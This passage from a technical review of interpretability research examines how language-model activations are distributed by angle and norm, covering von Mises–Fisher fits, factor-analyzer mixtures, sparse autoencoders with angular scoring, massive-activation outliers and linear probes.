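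$$\hat\kappa \approx \frac{\bar{R}\,(d - \bar{R}^2)}{1 - \bar{R}^2}$$

Take $d = 4{,}096$ and $\bar{R} = 0.6$. The estimate is $0.6 \times 4{,}095.64 / 0.64$, or about 3,840. To check it, one can use a lower bound on the Bessel ratio from *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026):

$$\bar{R} \ge \frac{\kappa}{\frac{d-1}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)^2 + \kappa^2}}$$

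At $\kappa = 3{,}840$ the bound is 0.6000, so the approximation has not noticeably underestimated the concentration.

With a $\kappa$ of 3,840 in 4,096 dimensions, a typical direction is 53 degrees from the mean, because there are so many perpendicular directions in which it can deviate. The same $\kappa$ would keep most directions within about two degrees of the mean in three dimensions.

Small samples lead to overestimates of $\kappa$. The average of $n$ unit vectors drawn uniformly at random has length about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 13 vectors that is 0.28, and in 4,096 dimensions the formula gives a $\kappa$ of about 1,230, although the true value is zero. This bias affects the largest mixtures, which divided roughly 820 endpoints among 64 components, or about 13 each. Sharing one $\kappa$ among the components makes the estimate steadier but does not remove the bias.

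### The held-out test

The passages came from about 350 documents. Mudarisov and colleagues assigned roughly 60 percent to training, 20 percent to validation and 20 percent to testing, and kept all passages from one document in the same set. They fitted each distribution to the training endpoints and used the validation endpoints to choose the width of the cap, the number of components in the mixture and the number of axes in the projected normal. To make these choices, they compared real and artificial endpoints on four measures, such as the cosines between pairs and the distances to nearest neighbours. They then refitted the chosen versions on the combined training and validation endpoints.

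To test each distribution, the researchers replaced the real alternatives with 256 artificial endpoints drawn from it. The test passages kept their real activations and their own real endpoints. At each layer, they compared the share of artificial endpoints that were competitors with the share of real alternatives that were. They repeated this with eight sets of artificial endpoints and averaged the results.

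The errors below are average differences between base-10 logarithms, so an error of 0.3 means the predicted share is off by roughly a factor of two. A small constant keeps the logarithm defined when the share is zero. The last column uses real endpoints from the training documents instead of artificial ones.

| Model | Projected normal | Mixture | Single von Mises–Fisher | Cap | Uniform sphere | Real endpoints |
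|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.033 | 0.086 | 0.329 | 0.379 | 0.537 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.348 | 0.266 | 1.910 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.117 | 0.195 | 0.429 | 0.365 | 1.278 | 0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.642 | 0.573 | 1.657 | 0.084 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.019 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.156 | 0.150 | 0.138 | 0.035 |

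The projected normal had the lowest error of the five distributions in every model except Gemma-7B, where the mixture's error was 0.001 lower. Both had lower error than the cap and the single von Mises–Fisher in all six models. But when Mudarisov and colleagues resampled the test documents, the projected normal was reliably better than the mixture only in Gemma-2B and the two Qwen models.

In most of the models, much of the improvement came from knowing the mean direction. In Gemma-7B, it reduced the error from 1.910 to 0.348, or from a factor of about 80 to about 2. It did not help at all in Llama-3-8B, where the uniform sphere did better than both the cap and the single von Mises–Fisher distribution.

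### Why one von Mises–Fisher distribution is not enough

In thousands of dimensions, samples from a von Mises–Fisher distribution are all about equally similar to one another, because the distribution is symmetric about its mean. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\bar{R} = 0.6$, the average cosine between two samples is $0.6^2$, or 0.36, and nearly all pairs fall between 0.32 and 0.40. The similarity between real endpoints varies more. In all six models, endpoints with the same most probable next token were closer together on average than other endpoints.

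The symmetry would also leave too few competitors. Once we set aside the shared mean direction, a single von Mises–Fisher distribution behaves like an even scatter in 4,095 dimensions, where a cosine of 0.1 with the endpoint rules out practically every alternative. If the real variation lies mostly along 100 axes, about 16 percent of the alternatives remain at that cosine. A projected normal can reproduce this larger share by stretching along those axes, and a mixture can do so by placing its components at different points along them.

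A mixture describes separate clusters, while this projected normal describes one stretched cloud. The test could not distinguish the two in Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, so a good fit does not show whether a model organizes its final activations into clusters. The fitted axes also have no established meaning. The test took each activation's real path as given, so it does not show how the layers produce that path. Mudarisov and colleagues suggest testing whether the model uses this geometry by changing activations that are close to gaining or losing a competitor and checking whether the prediction changes.

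The projected normal's narrow lead also needs replication. The project's files do not include the analysis code or the fitted distributions, and the paper lists how the projected normal was sampled among the details still to be resolved.

When Mudarisov and colleagues repeated the test with Euclidean distance, no distribution was consistently best. In Gemma-7B, all five had errors of at least 0.299, compared with 0.053 for real endpoints. The artificial endpoints paired each direction with a random norm, whereas real endpoints kept their own norms. Norm and direction are therefore probably related in this model, and a description of the directions alone misses that relation.

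### Where a von Mises–Fisher model works

A single von Mises–Fisher distribution is a reasonable choice when the spread is even by design. *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026) adds Gaussian noise, equal in every direction, to an activation and then normalizes the result. The exact distribution is a symmetric projected normal, which a von Mises–Fisher distribution approximates closely and is much simpler to use.

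Researchers often choose the von Mises–Fisher distribution partly for convenience. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses it rather than the more flexible Kent and Bingham distributions partly because the gradient of its log-density is constant, which simplifies training.

The detector of machine-written text by Liang and Li needs even less from the distribution. It assumes one von Mises–Fisher for the unit vectors $u$ of human texts and one for those of machine texts, with mean directions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same $\kappa$. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

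$$\kappa\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)\cdot u$$

Liang and Li set the threshold using a separate sample of human texts, so $\kappa$ does not affect the decision. The method is therefore a linear classifier on unit vectors, and its false alarm rate is controlled even if neither class is symmetric about its mean.

Before extracting $u$, the detector adds a learned vector to the activations in a middle layer to push the two classes apart, so its success is weak evidence about the shape of unmodified activations. After training on texts from ChatGPT, it caught all the ChatGPT texts in the test set and 83 percent of those from Claude Instant, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human texts. A random machine text scored higher than a random human text 99.6 percent of the time with activations from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 68.5 percent of the time with activations from Mistral-7B. Liang and Li suggest that mixtures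 might work better across different kinds of text.

In *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a mixture of 500 von Mises–Fisher distributions to the final embeddings of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. CLIP's training compares these embeddings by cosine, so a spherical description suits them better than it suits the residual stream. Before fitting the mixture, Yu and colleagues whitened the embeddings and then normalized them. Whitening evens out the embeddings' spread, which removes the unevenness that a projected normal would have to model. They argue that without whitening, the components would line up with the few axes of greatest variation instead of with meaningful groups.

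They compared this mixture with an earlier method that fits a single round Gaussian to the whitened embeddings. The Gaussian's density depends only on the norm of the whitened embedding, and the mixture's only on its direction. They tested how well each method distinguished images like those in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, from unfamiliar ones. With thresholds that accepted 95 percent of the familiar images, the Gaussian accepted 68 percent of the unfamiliar images and the mixture 48 percent. When the familiar images came only from rare categories, the Gaussian accepted 75 percent and the mixture 33 percent.

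This does not prove that direction is more informative than norm, because the two methods also differ in their number of components. A single von Mises–Fisher distribution would probably have failed here, since whitening moves the mean to zero and leaves little or no shared direction to fit. The mixture may also have had an advantage because Yu and colleagues fitted the densities and evaluated rare categories on the same MS-COCO validation images, and 500 components can adapt to about 5,000 images much more closely than one Gaussian can. With another image model, BLIP-2, the result on rare categories improved only from 46.7 to 45.6 percent.

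The norm was still necessary for generating images. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues repeatedly decoded embeddings into images and encoded them again, using the mixture to pull each embedding's direction back toward familiar ones. Before decoding, they restored the norm the whitened embedding had before the correction.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

One can also model clusters and uneven spread together, without dividing by the norm. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activations with a mixture of factor analyzers. Each component is a region with a centre $\mu_k$ and a few axes of variation, the columns of a matrix $W_k$:

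$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

Here $z$ holds the activation's coordinates along the axes and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Each Gaussian is nearly the same as the one Mudarisov and colleagues used for their projected normal, but this model has thousands of them and keeps the norms.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with 10 axes per region, on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region in Llama covers film and fiction genres. Moving an activation toward its centre makes words such as "thriller" and "sitcom" more likely, and its axes separate fantasy, television and spy stories. A theme often extends over several regions. When a language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61 percent of the regions had at least one neighbour with the same theme. The number of regions is therefore a poor estimate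 of the number of concepts.

To test whether these regions matter to the model's computation, Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark for localization. A method has to find the part of an activation that holds a certain piece of information, such as the continent a city is in. The benchmark then changes that part and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. The multiple-choice task concerns the position of the correct answer. These are the accuracies in percent, with distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method, for comparison:

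| Task | Model | Principal components | SAE | Factor analyzers | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2-2B | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | Gemma-2-2B | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | Gemma-2-2B | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2-2B | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Continent | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
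| Country | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The factor analyzers beat the sparse autoencoders on all eight tasks. Different training data may explain part of the gap, because Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures on the benchmark's own examples for this test and took the SAE scores from the earlier benchmark paper.

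A single factor analyzer did as well as the mixture on the three geography tasks, so those tasks give no evidence that separate regions are needed. On the multiple-choice task, the single analyzer reached only about 35 percent in both models. Using the mixture's centres without its axes lowered Gemma's score on that task from 80 to 39 percent, so both the separate regions and the axes matter there. These results are stronger evidence about computation than a good fit, because the test changes activations and measures what the model does next.

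To steer the model, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation $x$ part of the way toward a region's centre $\mu$, to $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu$. A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The median combined score was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher in Llama-3.1-8B, though results were weaker at layer 8 of Llama. The text expressed the concept more strongly but was somewhat less fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method, as did ReFT-r1, which learns its steering directions from labelled examples.

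Adding the centre to the activation worked much less well than moving toward it. In a test on 100 regions in Gemma, the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.12. Shafran and colleagues explain this by saying that a centre is a position, so it makes no sense as an offset. But the two operations are closely related:

$$(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu = (1-\alpha)\left(x + \tfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\mu\right)$$

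Moving $x$ halfway to the centre $\mu$ ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives a vector with the same direction as $x + \mu$ but half its length. If $x$ and $\mu$ both have norm 100 and are 60 degrees apart, the results have norms of 87 and 173. The next sublayer receives the same input in both cases, but its output changes the direction of the longer activation less. If the researchers added the centres at full length, the lower score must come from the larger norms or from the coarser set of strengths they tried.

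## Sparse autoencoders that score features by angle

In a standard sparse autoencoder, a long activation gets higher scores than a short one that points the same way. Naihin and Stambler replaced this score with one that depends mainly on the angle. Single features then identified human concepts much more accurately on a common benchmark. The reason is less clear, but a few tokens with extreme norms may account for much of the gain.

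### How the norm affects the choice of features

Each feature in an SAE's dictionary has an encoder vector for scoring and a decoder direction for reconstruction. An OpenAI paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), defines a widely used encoder:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right)$$

Here $b$ is a learned centre, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If $x_c = x - b$ is the centred activation and $w_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, the score is

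$$w_i \cdot x_c = \|w_i\|\,\|x_c\|\cos\theta_i$$

When each token keeps its own $k$ highest scores, the activation's norm multiplies all of them equally, so it changes how strongly the features fire but not which ones are kept. Naihin and Stambler mostly used a variant called BatchTopK, which ranks the scores of a whole batch of tokens together and keeps 80 per token on average. Tokens whose activations have larger norms therefore tend to keep more features.

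Suppose one slot is left. A token with norm 50 has a cosine of 0.8 with one feature, an angle of 37 degrees, so its score is 40. A second token, with norm 500, has a cosine of only 0.1 with another feature, an angle of 84 degrees, which is almost perpendicular. Its score is 50, so it gets the slot.

### A learned exponent for the norm

The new score raises the norm to a power $a$:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b'}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos\theta_i + c_i$$

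The scale $e^{b'}$ and the offset $c_i$ are learned. With $a = 1$, the score is the usual inner product for encoder vectors of length one, and with $a = 0$ only the angle matters. In the example, without the scale and offset, the first token scores 2.2 and the second 0.5 when $a = 0.26$. The first token scores higher for any $a$ below 0.90.

In the global version, all features share one exponent, which training adjusts along with the other weights. In the per-feature version, each feature has its own exponent and scale.

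The simplest angular score, with $a$ fixed at 0 and no scale, explained only 0.9 percent of the variance in the activations in a short run at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, and 97 percent of the features were dead (they never fired). Activations at that layer have a norm of about 407, and the decoder could not produce vectors that long because no score could exceed 1. With weights of at most 1, eighty decoder directions of length one add up to a vector of length at most 80 if they all point the same way, and at most about 9 if they are perpendicular. Adding a learned scale raised the explained variance to 45 percent, but a single constant could not suit tokens of different norms, and 76 percent of the features were still dead.

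A purely angular score can work if the decoder receives the norm separately. Naihin and Stambler also built a version that fixes $a$ at 0, has the decoder produce a direction, and multiplies that direction by the activation's original norm. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE. A learned exponent above 0 may therefore show only that the decoder needs some information about the norm, not that the norm helps to detect concepts.

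In the per-feature version at layer 27, features that acquired larger exponents scored higher on long activations. This raised the threshold for all the others, and 83 percent of the dictionary's features died. Writing each exponent as a shared base plus an individual offset reduced the share of dead features to 0.4 percent.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

The main run trained SAEs with dictionaries of 65,536 features on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The SAEs differed only in how they scored features. Naihin and Stambler evaluated them with *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs.

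The most important test here is sparse probing, which measures how well a few features can classify texts. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the standard form, which has 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. The test averages each feature's activation over the tokens of a text, then trains a classifier on the best one, two or five features. A high score with one feature means that a feature in the dictionary closely matches the concept being tested.

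| | Standard | Global exponent | Per-feature exponents | $a = 0$, norm restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 77.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy with one feature | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 | 0.783 |
| Learned exponent | – | 0.26 | 0.08 on average | 0 (fixed) |

The first three columns are averages over three training runs, and the last is from a single run. The gain of 14 to 15 percentage points is far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 1.3 points. The gain fell to about 9 or 10 points when the classifier could use five features.

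The gain also varied across tasks. In one run, the per-feature version raised accuracy from 0.644 to 0.992 on languages and from 0.515 to 0.813 on programming languages, but only from 0.712 to 0.715 on product categories. Without the two language tasks, the average gain was 9.1 points.

Individual features did not become easier to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would fire. By this test, 20.1 percent of the standard features were interpretable, compared with 21.3 percent in the global version and 19.2 percent in the per-feature version. Any advantage of the angular dictionary must therefore come from covering more of the tested concepts or making them easier for a classifier to detect.

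Naihin and Stambler take the small exponents as further evidence for angular scoring, since training could have raised them to 1 and no feature's exponent went above 0.5. But the exponents started at 0. At layer 27, their average was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, so they may still have been rising. A run that started at $a = 1$ would be a better test, which they leave for future work.

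### Missing features or misread ones

Naihin and Stambler argue that the standard SAE fails to learn many features for concepts because features that respond to long activations take the available slots. To test this, they paired a feature from the standard dictionary with one from the per-feature dictionary when their decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7 and their activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. This gave 8,661 pairs and left 55,789 standard features unpaired. The unpaired standard features fired mostly on long activations, with 86 percent of their activity in the quarter of tokens with the highest norms, compared with 57 percent for unpaired features in the angular dictionary.

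When the classifier could use only paired features, the gap in accuracy fell from 14.9 to 2.0 points. With five features, the unpaired standard features added nothing, while the unpaired angular ones added 7.8 points. Naihin and Stambler conclude that about 87 percent of the gain comes from features that the standard SAE never learned.

That conclusion depends on how the features are paired. Standard activations grow with the norm, so a few tokens with extremely large norms can dominate their correlations. Two features could point the same way and still go unpaired because one fires a hundred times more strongly on those tokens. When Naihin and Stambler compared only decoder directions, 73 to 78 percent of features had a mutual nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, though far fewer were nearly identical.

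Another of their experiments suggests that the standard dictionary does contain the missing concepts. They trained both kinds of SAE on 50 million tokens, then kept the weights fixed and exchanged the scores:

| Trained with | Scored with | Variance explained | Accuracy with one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | Inner product | 70.9% | 0.694 |
| Inner product | Angular score | 59.9% | 0.763 |
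| Angular score | Angular score | 70.7% | 0.766 |
| Angular score | Inner product | 61.2% | 0.698 |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on which score was used at test time. With the angular score, the standard SAE's weights gave nearly the same accuracy as the angular SAE's, so the standard SAE's encoder vectors must already have pointed in useful directions. Swapping the scores makes the reconstruction much worse, so it is not a practical shortcut. But the accuracy result is hard to reconcile with the claim that most of the gain comes from concepts the standard SAE never learned, unless the 500-million-token dictionaries differ from the ones in these smaller runs.

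Naihin and Stambler also checked whether long activations distort training by producing larger gradients. The gradient of the standard score with respect to $w_i$ is $x_c$, so an activation ten times as long makes this gradient ten times as large. To weaken this effect, they divided each token's loss by its activation's norm or by the square of that norm. Accuracy rose only from 0.530 to 0.532 and 0.536, respectively, while the angular SAE reached 0.648, so unequal gradients explain very little of the gap.

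Competition between tokens does not explain all of it either. In these runs, each token kept its own 80 highest scores, so tokens could not take slots from one another:

| Selection for each token | Score | Dead features | Accuracy with one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest scores | Standard | 91.7% | 0.731 |
| Largest scores | Standard, encoder vectors of length one | 80.5% | 0.645 |
| Largest scores | Angular | 6.1% | 0.802 |
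| Largest absolute scores | Standard | 92.4% | 0.690 |
| Largest absolute scores | Standard, encoder vectors of length one | 0.0% | 0.668 |
| Largest absolute scores | Angular | 6.2% | 0.827 |

Within a token, SAEs with encoder vectors of length one rank features by cosine, apart from the effect of the encoder's offsets. The angular score ranks them in nearly the same way. The main difference is that the activations of these SAEs still grow in proportion to the norm, yet their accuracy was 16 points lower. Together with the results of exchanging the scores, this suggests that the strength of the activations matters at least as much as the choice of features.

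Accuracies from different experiments are not comparable. For a standard SAE with BatchTopK at layer 18, trained on 50 million tokens with the same dictionary size and sparsity, Naihin and Stambler report accuracies of 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in three places. The angular SAE was better each time, by 7 to 12 points, but the baselines differ by up to 20 points.

The angular dictionary also did better when Naihin and Stambler removed the features that best predicted a concept and compared the intended effect on the model's output with the side effects. With two features removed, the intended effect was 5.6 times the side effects for the standard SAE and 8.4 times for the angular one. With 500 removed, the ratios were 1.4 and 21.8. The intended effects were still similar (0.44 for the standard SAE and 0.37 for the angular one), but the side effects were 0.30 and 0.017. When Naihin and Stambler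 amplified single features instead, the two dictionaries changed the output by the same amount.

### How much depends on extreme tokens

The first token and a few others can have enormous norms because of massive activations. The published training recipe does not mention excluding these tokens. Some of the analysis clearly included them, since the tokens on which unpaired standard features fired had an average norm of 9,689, compared with a typical norm of about 98 at layer 18.

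Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much these tokens matter at the same layer of the same model. The first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 99.1 percent of the variance across all tokens. It accounted for 2.5 percent after they dropped the 0.82 percent of tokens with the largest norms, about one token per 128-token passage.

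So much variance in one direction makes the usual measure of reconstruction unreliable. If a share $w_1$ of the variance lies along the first component and the SAE reconstructs that component almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the component}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

With $w_1 = 0.99$, the error on everything else is 100 times the overall figure. In Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance in everything else unexplained.

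This raises doubts about one of Naihin and Stambler's most striking results. In the quarter of tokens with the highest norms, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations. Its explained variance was −184, which means that the squared error was 185 times the variance. The explained variance was 0.33 for the global version and 0.25 for the per-feature version. It was −136 for a standard SAE from another group, so the failure was not limited to one training run.

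But the standard SAE's error in the top quarter of tokens is hard to reconcile with its explaining 77 percent of the variance overall. That error is 185 times the variance within the quarter, so it adds 46 times that variance to the average error over all tokens. For the SAE to explain 77 percent overall, the total variance would have to be at least 200 times the variance within the top quarter. Naihin and Stambler do say that the variance within this quarter is small, but Delisle and Tan's measurements suggest otherwise, since the extreme tokens supply nearly all the variance and would all fall in the top quarter. The 77 percent figure and the 185-fold error probably come from different samples of tokens. The average variance explained over the other three quarters is 76 percent, close to the overall figure.

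The gradient experiment has a similar discrepancy. Naihin and Stambler report an explained variance of at least 97 percent in one place and 72 to 73 percent in another, with the same accuracies of 0.530 and 0.648. This could happen if one evaluation included extreme tokens and the other excluded them.

If the evaluation included extreme tokens that were missing from training, that alone could explain the −184. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 without extreme tokens and tested them on all tokens. The error was 3.5 times the variance, compared with 0.4 percent of the variance for SAEs trained with those tokens. An angular SAE would avoid the largest errors whether or not it had trained on extreme tokens. With an exponent of 0.26, an activation 100 times as long gets scores only 3.3 times as high, so the reconstruction cannot become so large.

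Extreme tokens could also distort the probing test, because it averages activations over a text. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, nearly all of norm 100, and a feature for French fires on 20 of them with a cosine of 0.3. With a standard score, those 20 tokens add 600 to the total. If the first token has norm 10,000 and a cosine of 0.1 with the feature, it adds 1,000. Its contribution to the average would double in a text half as long, so the length of the text could affect the result more than the language does. With an exponent of 0.26 on the norm, the 20 French tokens add 19.9 and the first token adds 1.1.

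*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* notes that the benchmark excludes special start tokens. This removes the extreme first token in models such as Gemma, but Qwen models normally begin with an ordinary token, which stays in the average. The distortion would explain why the standard SAE scored only 0.644 on languages, even though Naihin and Stambler found in a separate check that it had a feature that fired strongly on French text and not on other text. It would also fit the exchange of scores.

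Some evidence contradicts this explanation. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on eight models with the first principal component removed, then ran their own probing test. With 20 features, average accuracy changed by less than one point in every model. With one feature, it changed by between −2.6 and +1.8 points, far less than a gain of 14 points. However, they selected features by whether the features fired, not how strongly, and kept the 64 highest scores for each token, and both choices limit the influence of the norm.

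Naihin and Stambler did not test a standard SAE after dropping extreme tokens from both the training data and the averages. They released their code and the three main SAEs, so others could at least repeat the probing test without those tokens. No one appears to have published an independent replication of their results.

Dropping only the first token reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan instead recommend removing the first component before the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the error outside that component by 34 percent.

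Removing the dominant component also made the most important features more reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared when they retrained the SAE from a different starting point. In the models with a dominant component, only 4 to 40 percent reappeared, compared with 73 to 99.5 percent after they removed the component. With a standard SAE, different runs had built the same large component out of different sets of features.

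### Normalizing the inputs

A simpler alternative to changing the score is to divide each activation by its norm before it enters an ordinary SAE. The closest test of this is the version that fixes $a$ at 0 and restores the norm afterwards, though it also gives all encoder vectors length one. It gained 11.6 points over the standard SAE, compared with 13.3 for the version that learns a global exponent and 14.9 for the version that learns one per feature, so most of the benefit does not require a learned exponent.

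Researchers had normalized SAE inputs before. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) scaled the activations of GPT-2 Small to a norm of $\sqrt{768}$. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 subtract the mean of each activation's coordinates, then divide by its norm, much as LayerNorm does. By contrast, *SAEBench* and *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, divide all activations by a single constant. This makes training settings easier to reuse at other layers, but it doesn't change the activations' relative lengths, so if one was 100 times as long as another, it still is. *Gemma Scope* also leaves out start, end and padding tokens.

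Normalizing each activation does little to improve reconstruction. Delisle and Tan compared several treatments, converting the reconstructions back to the original scale before measuring the error. In GPT-2, an SAE with unit-norm inputs failed to explain 13.8 percent of the variance outside the first component, compared with 13.7 percent for a standard SAE. In Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting the coordinate mean and dividing by the norm raised the unexplained share from 32 to 47 percent. Delisle and Tan did not run the probing test on these SAEs, so their results do not contradict the benefit that Naihin and Stambler found.

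Centring matters as well. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show what can go wrong without it. For activations with mean $\mu$, the score is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

If the mean is large compared with the differences between tokens, the first term dominates. A feature whose encoder vector points away from the mean then scores negative on every token and never fires. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ratio of the mean's size to the variation between tokens predicted how many features were dead at the start of training. Subtracting the mean eliminated the dead features caused by outliers. The SAEs of Naihin and Stambler start from the geometric median instead, which a few extreme tokens can barely move.

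### Whitening the inputs

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, making the variance equal in every direction, and then trained SAEs on them. Each SAE selected features in the whitened space, but the training loss compared the reconstruction with the activation on the original scale.

| | Standard, TopK | Whitened, TopK | Standard, ReLU | Whitened, ReLU |
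|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 83.7% | 79.4% | 81.3% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy with one feature | 0.754 | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.812 |

The ReLU SAEs keep all positive scores and use a penalty to make most of them zero. In both designs, whitening raised accuracy by about 5.5 points and lowered explained variance by about 4 points. Results on two other tests, which remove features and check whether only the intended concept is affected, improved with the ReLU design but did not change significantly with TopK.

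Whitening and angular scoring solve different problems. A whitened SAE still uses inner products, so activations that are long in the whitened space still get higher scores. But whitening does reduce the influence of massive activations. Suppose 0.82 percent of tokens have a huge value $M$ in one direction and the others have a value near zero. The standard deviation in that direction is $0.09M$, so whitening reduces the huge value to about 11. A typical whitened activation in 4,096 dimensions has a norm of 64, so these tokens would no longer stand out. Some of the benefit of whitening could therefore come from its effect on these same tokens.

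The effect of whitening depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39 percent but made the total error 2.4 times as large. Whitening reduced the error outside the first component by less than 2 percent in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and slightly increased that error in Gemma-2-2B.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also trained SAEs on whitened activations from Gemma-2-2B. One of these SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.765 with a single feature, but on a different set of 113 tasks, so the result does not replicate the earlier improvement. It would be more useful to compare whitening, angular scoring and both together on the same model and tasks.

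All these comparisons rely on probing benchmarks, which have limitations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits the tests in *SAEBench*. Delisle and Tan report that the audit found several tests that are noisy and do not track how well an SAE recovers features known in advance.

### Where angular scoring helps less

On Gemma-2-2B, the angular score improved accuracy with one feature by only 3.4 points. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to the model's width of 2,304 coordinates per activation, because the average gain in their Qwen3 tests was 5.3 points at a width of 2,048, 11.7 at 2,560 and 9.2 at 4,096. But the small gain could also be due to a lack of massive activations, which earlier tests found in this model only when the prompt included its start token. The benchmark excludes that token.

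Angular scoring had a clearer benefit on Gemma when Naihin and Stambler turned off the extra loss that normally revives dead features. Without it, between 54 and 69 percent of the standard SAE's features died, compared with at most 0.1 percent of the angular SAE's. Most SAE training includes such a loss, so this benefit matters less in practice.

The advantage disappears in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, although the evidence comes from a different test. For each feature of a standard SAE, Naihin and Stambler removed its decoder direction from many activations, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and checked whether the cosine or the inner product correlated better with that change. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine correlated better for all features at layer 8 but for only 40 percent at layer 24. In Falcon-7B, it correlated better for at least 90 percent of features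 in shallow layers but for only 40 to 47 percent in deep ones.

The results of this test do not always match those of probing. At layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, the cosine was the better predictor for only about 44 percent of features, yet an angular SAE trained on 50 million tokens had a probing accuracy of 0.786, compared with 0.613 for a standard SAE trained on 500 million. The results from the LayerNorm models therefore do not show that angular SAEs would do worse at probing. The SAEs for those models were also trained on only about 5 million tokens.

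The per-feature version did worse than the standard SAE on only one task, sentiment. In a single run, accuracy was 0.915 for the standard SAE, 0.924 for the global version, 0.880 for the per-feature version and 0.795 for the version with $a$ fixed at 0. Among the angular versions, accuracy fell as the score used less of the norm. This suggests the norm carries some information about sentiment, or at least correlates with it, so a researcher studying sentiment should check before discarding it.

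Angular SAEs are also more sensitive to changes in norm. If an activation doubles in length, a standard SAE's scores and reconstruction also double, apart from the effect of its offsets. In an angular SAE with an exponent of 0.26, the scores rise by only 20 percent, so the reconstruction is too short unless more features become active. When Naihin and Stambler multiplied norms by random factors between 0.5 and 2 during training, the explained variance fell by 4.5 to 5.8 percent for the angular SAE and by 1.8 to 3.4 percent for the standard one. Further training that changes the norms of a model's activations could cause similar errors.

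The angular score measures the cosine from a learned centre instead of the origin and ignores the gain, so its angles differ slightly from those the model uses. Naihin and Stambler suggest multiplying $x_c$ by the gain before computing the cosine, but have not tested this. It would also require choosing which gain to use, because a residual-stream activation passes through many normalization layers with different gains.

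## Probes on raw, unit-norm and norm-only activations

A linear probe learns from labelled examples, so its training can compensate for the norm in ways an SAE's training cannot. For three common concepts, dividing activations by their norms changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point. It is less clear which direction represents a concept, because the best direction for detecting it is usually not the best one for changing it.

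### How the norm enters a linear probe

A probe on raw activations predicts that a concept is present if $w \cdot x > b$, where $b$ is a threshold. With the same $w$ and $b$, a probe on unit vectors uses the rule $w \cdot x/\|x\| > b$. Dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign, so the two rules always agree when $b = 0$. For any other threshold, multiplying the second rule by the norm shows the difference:

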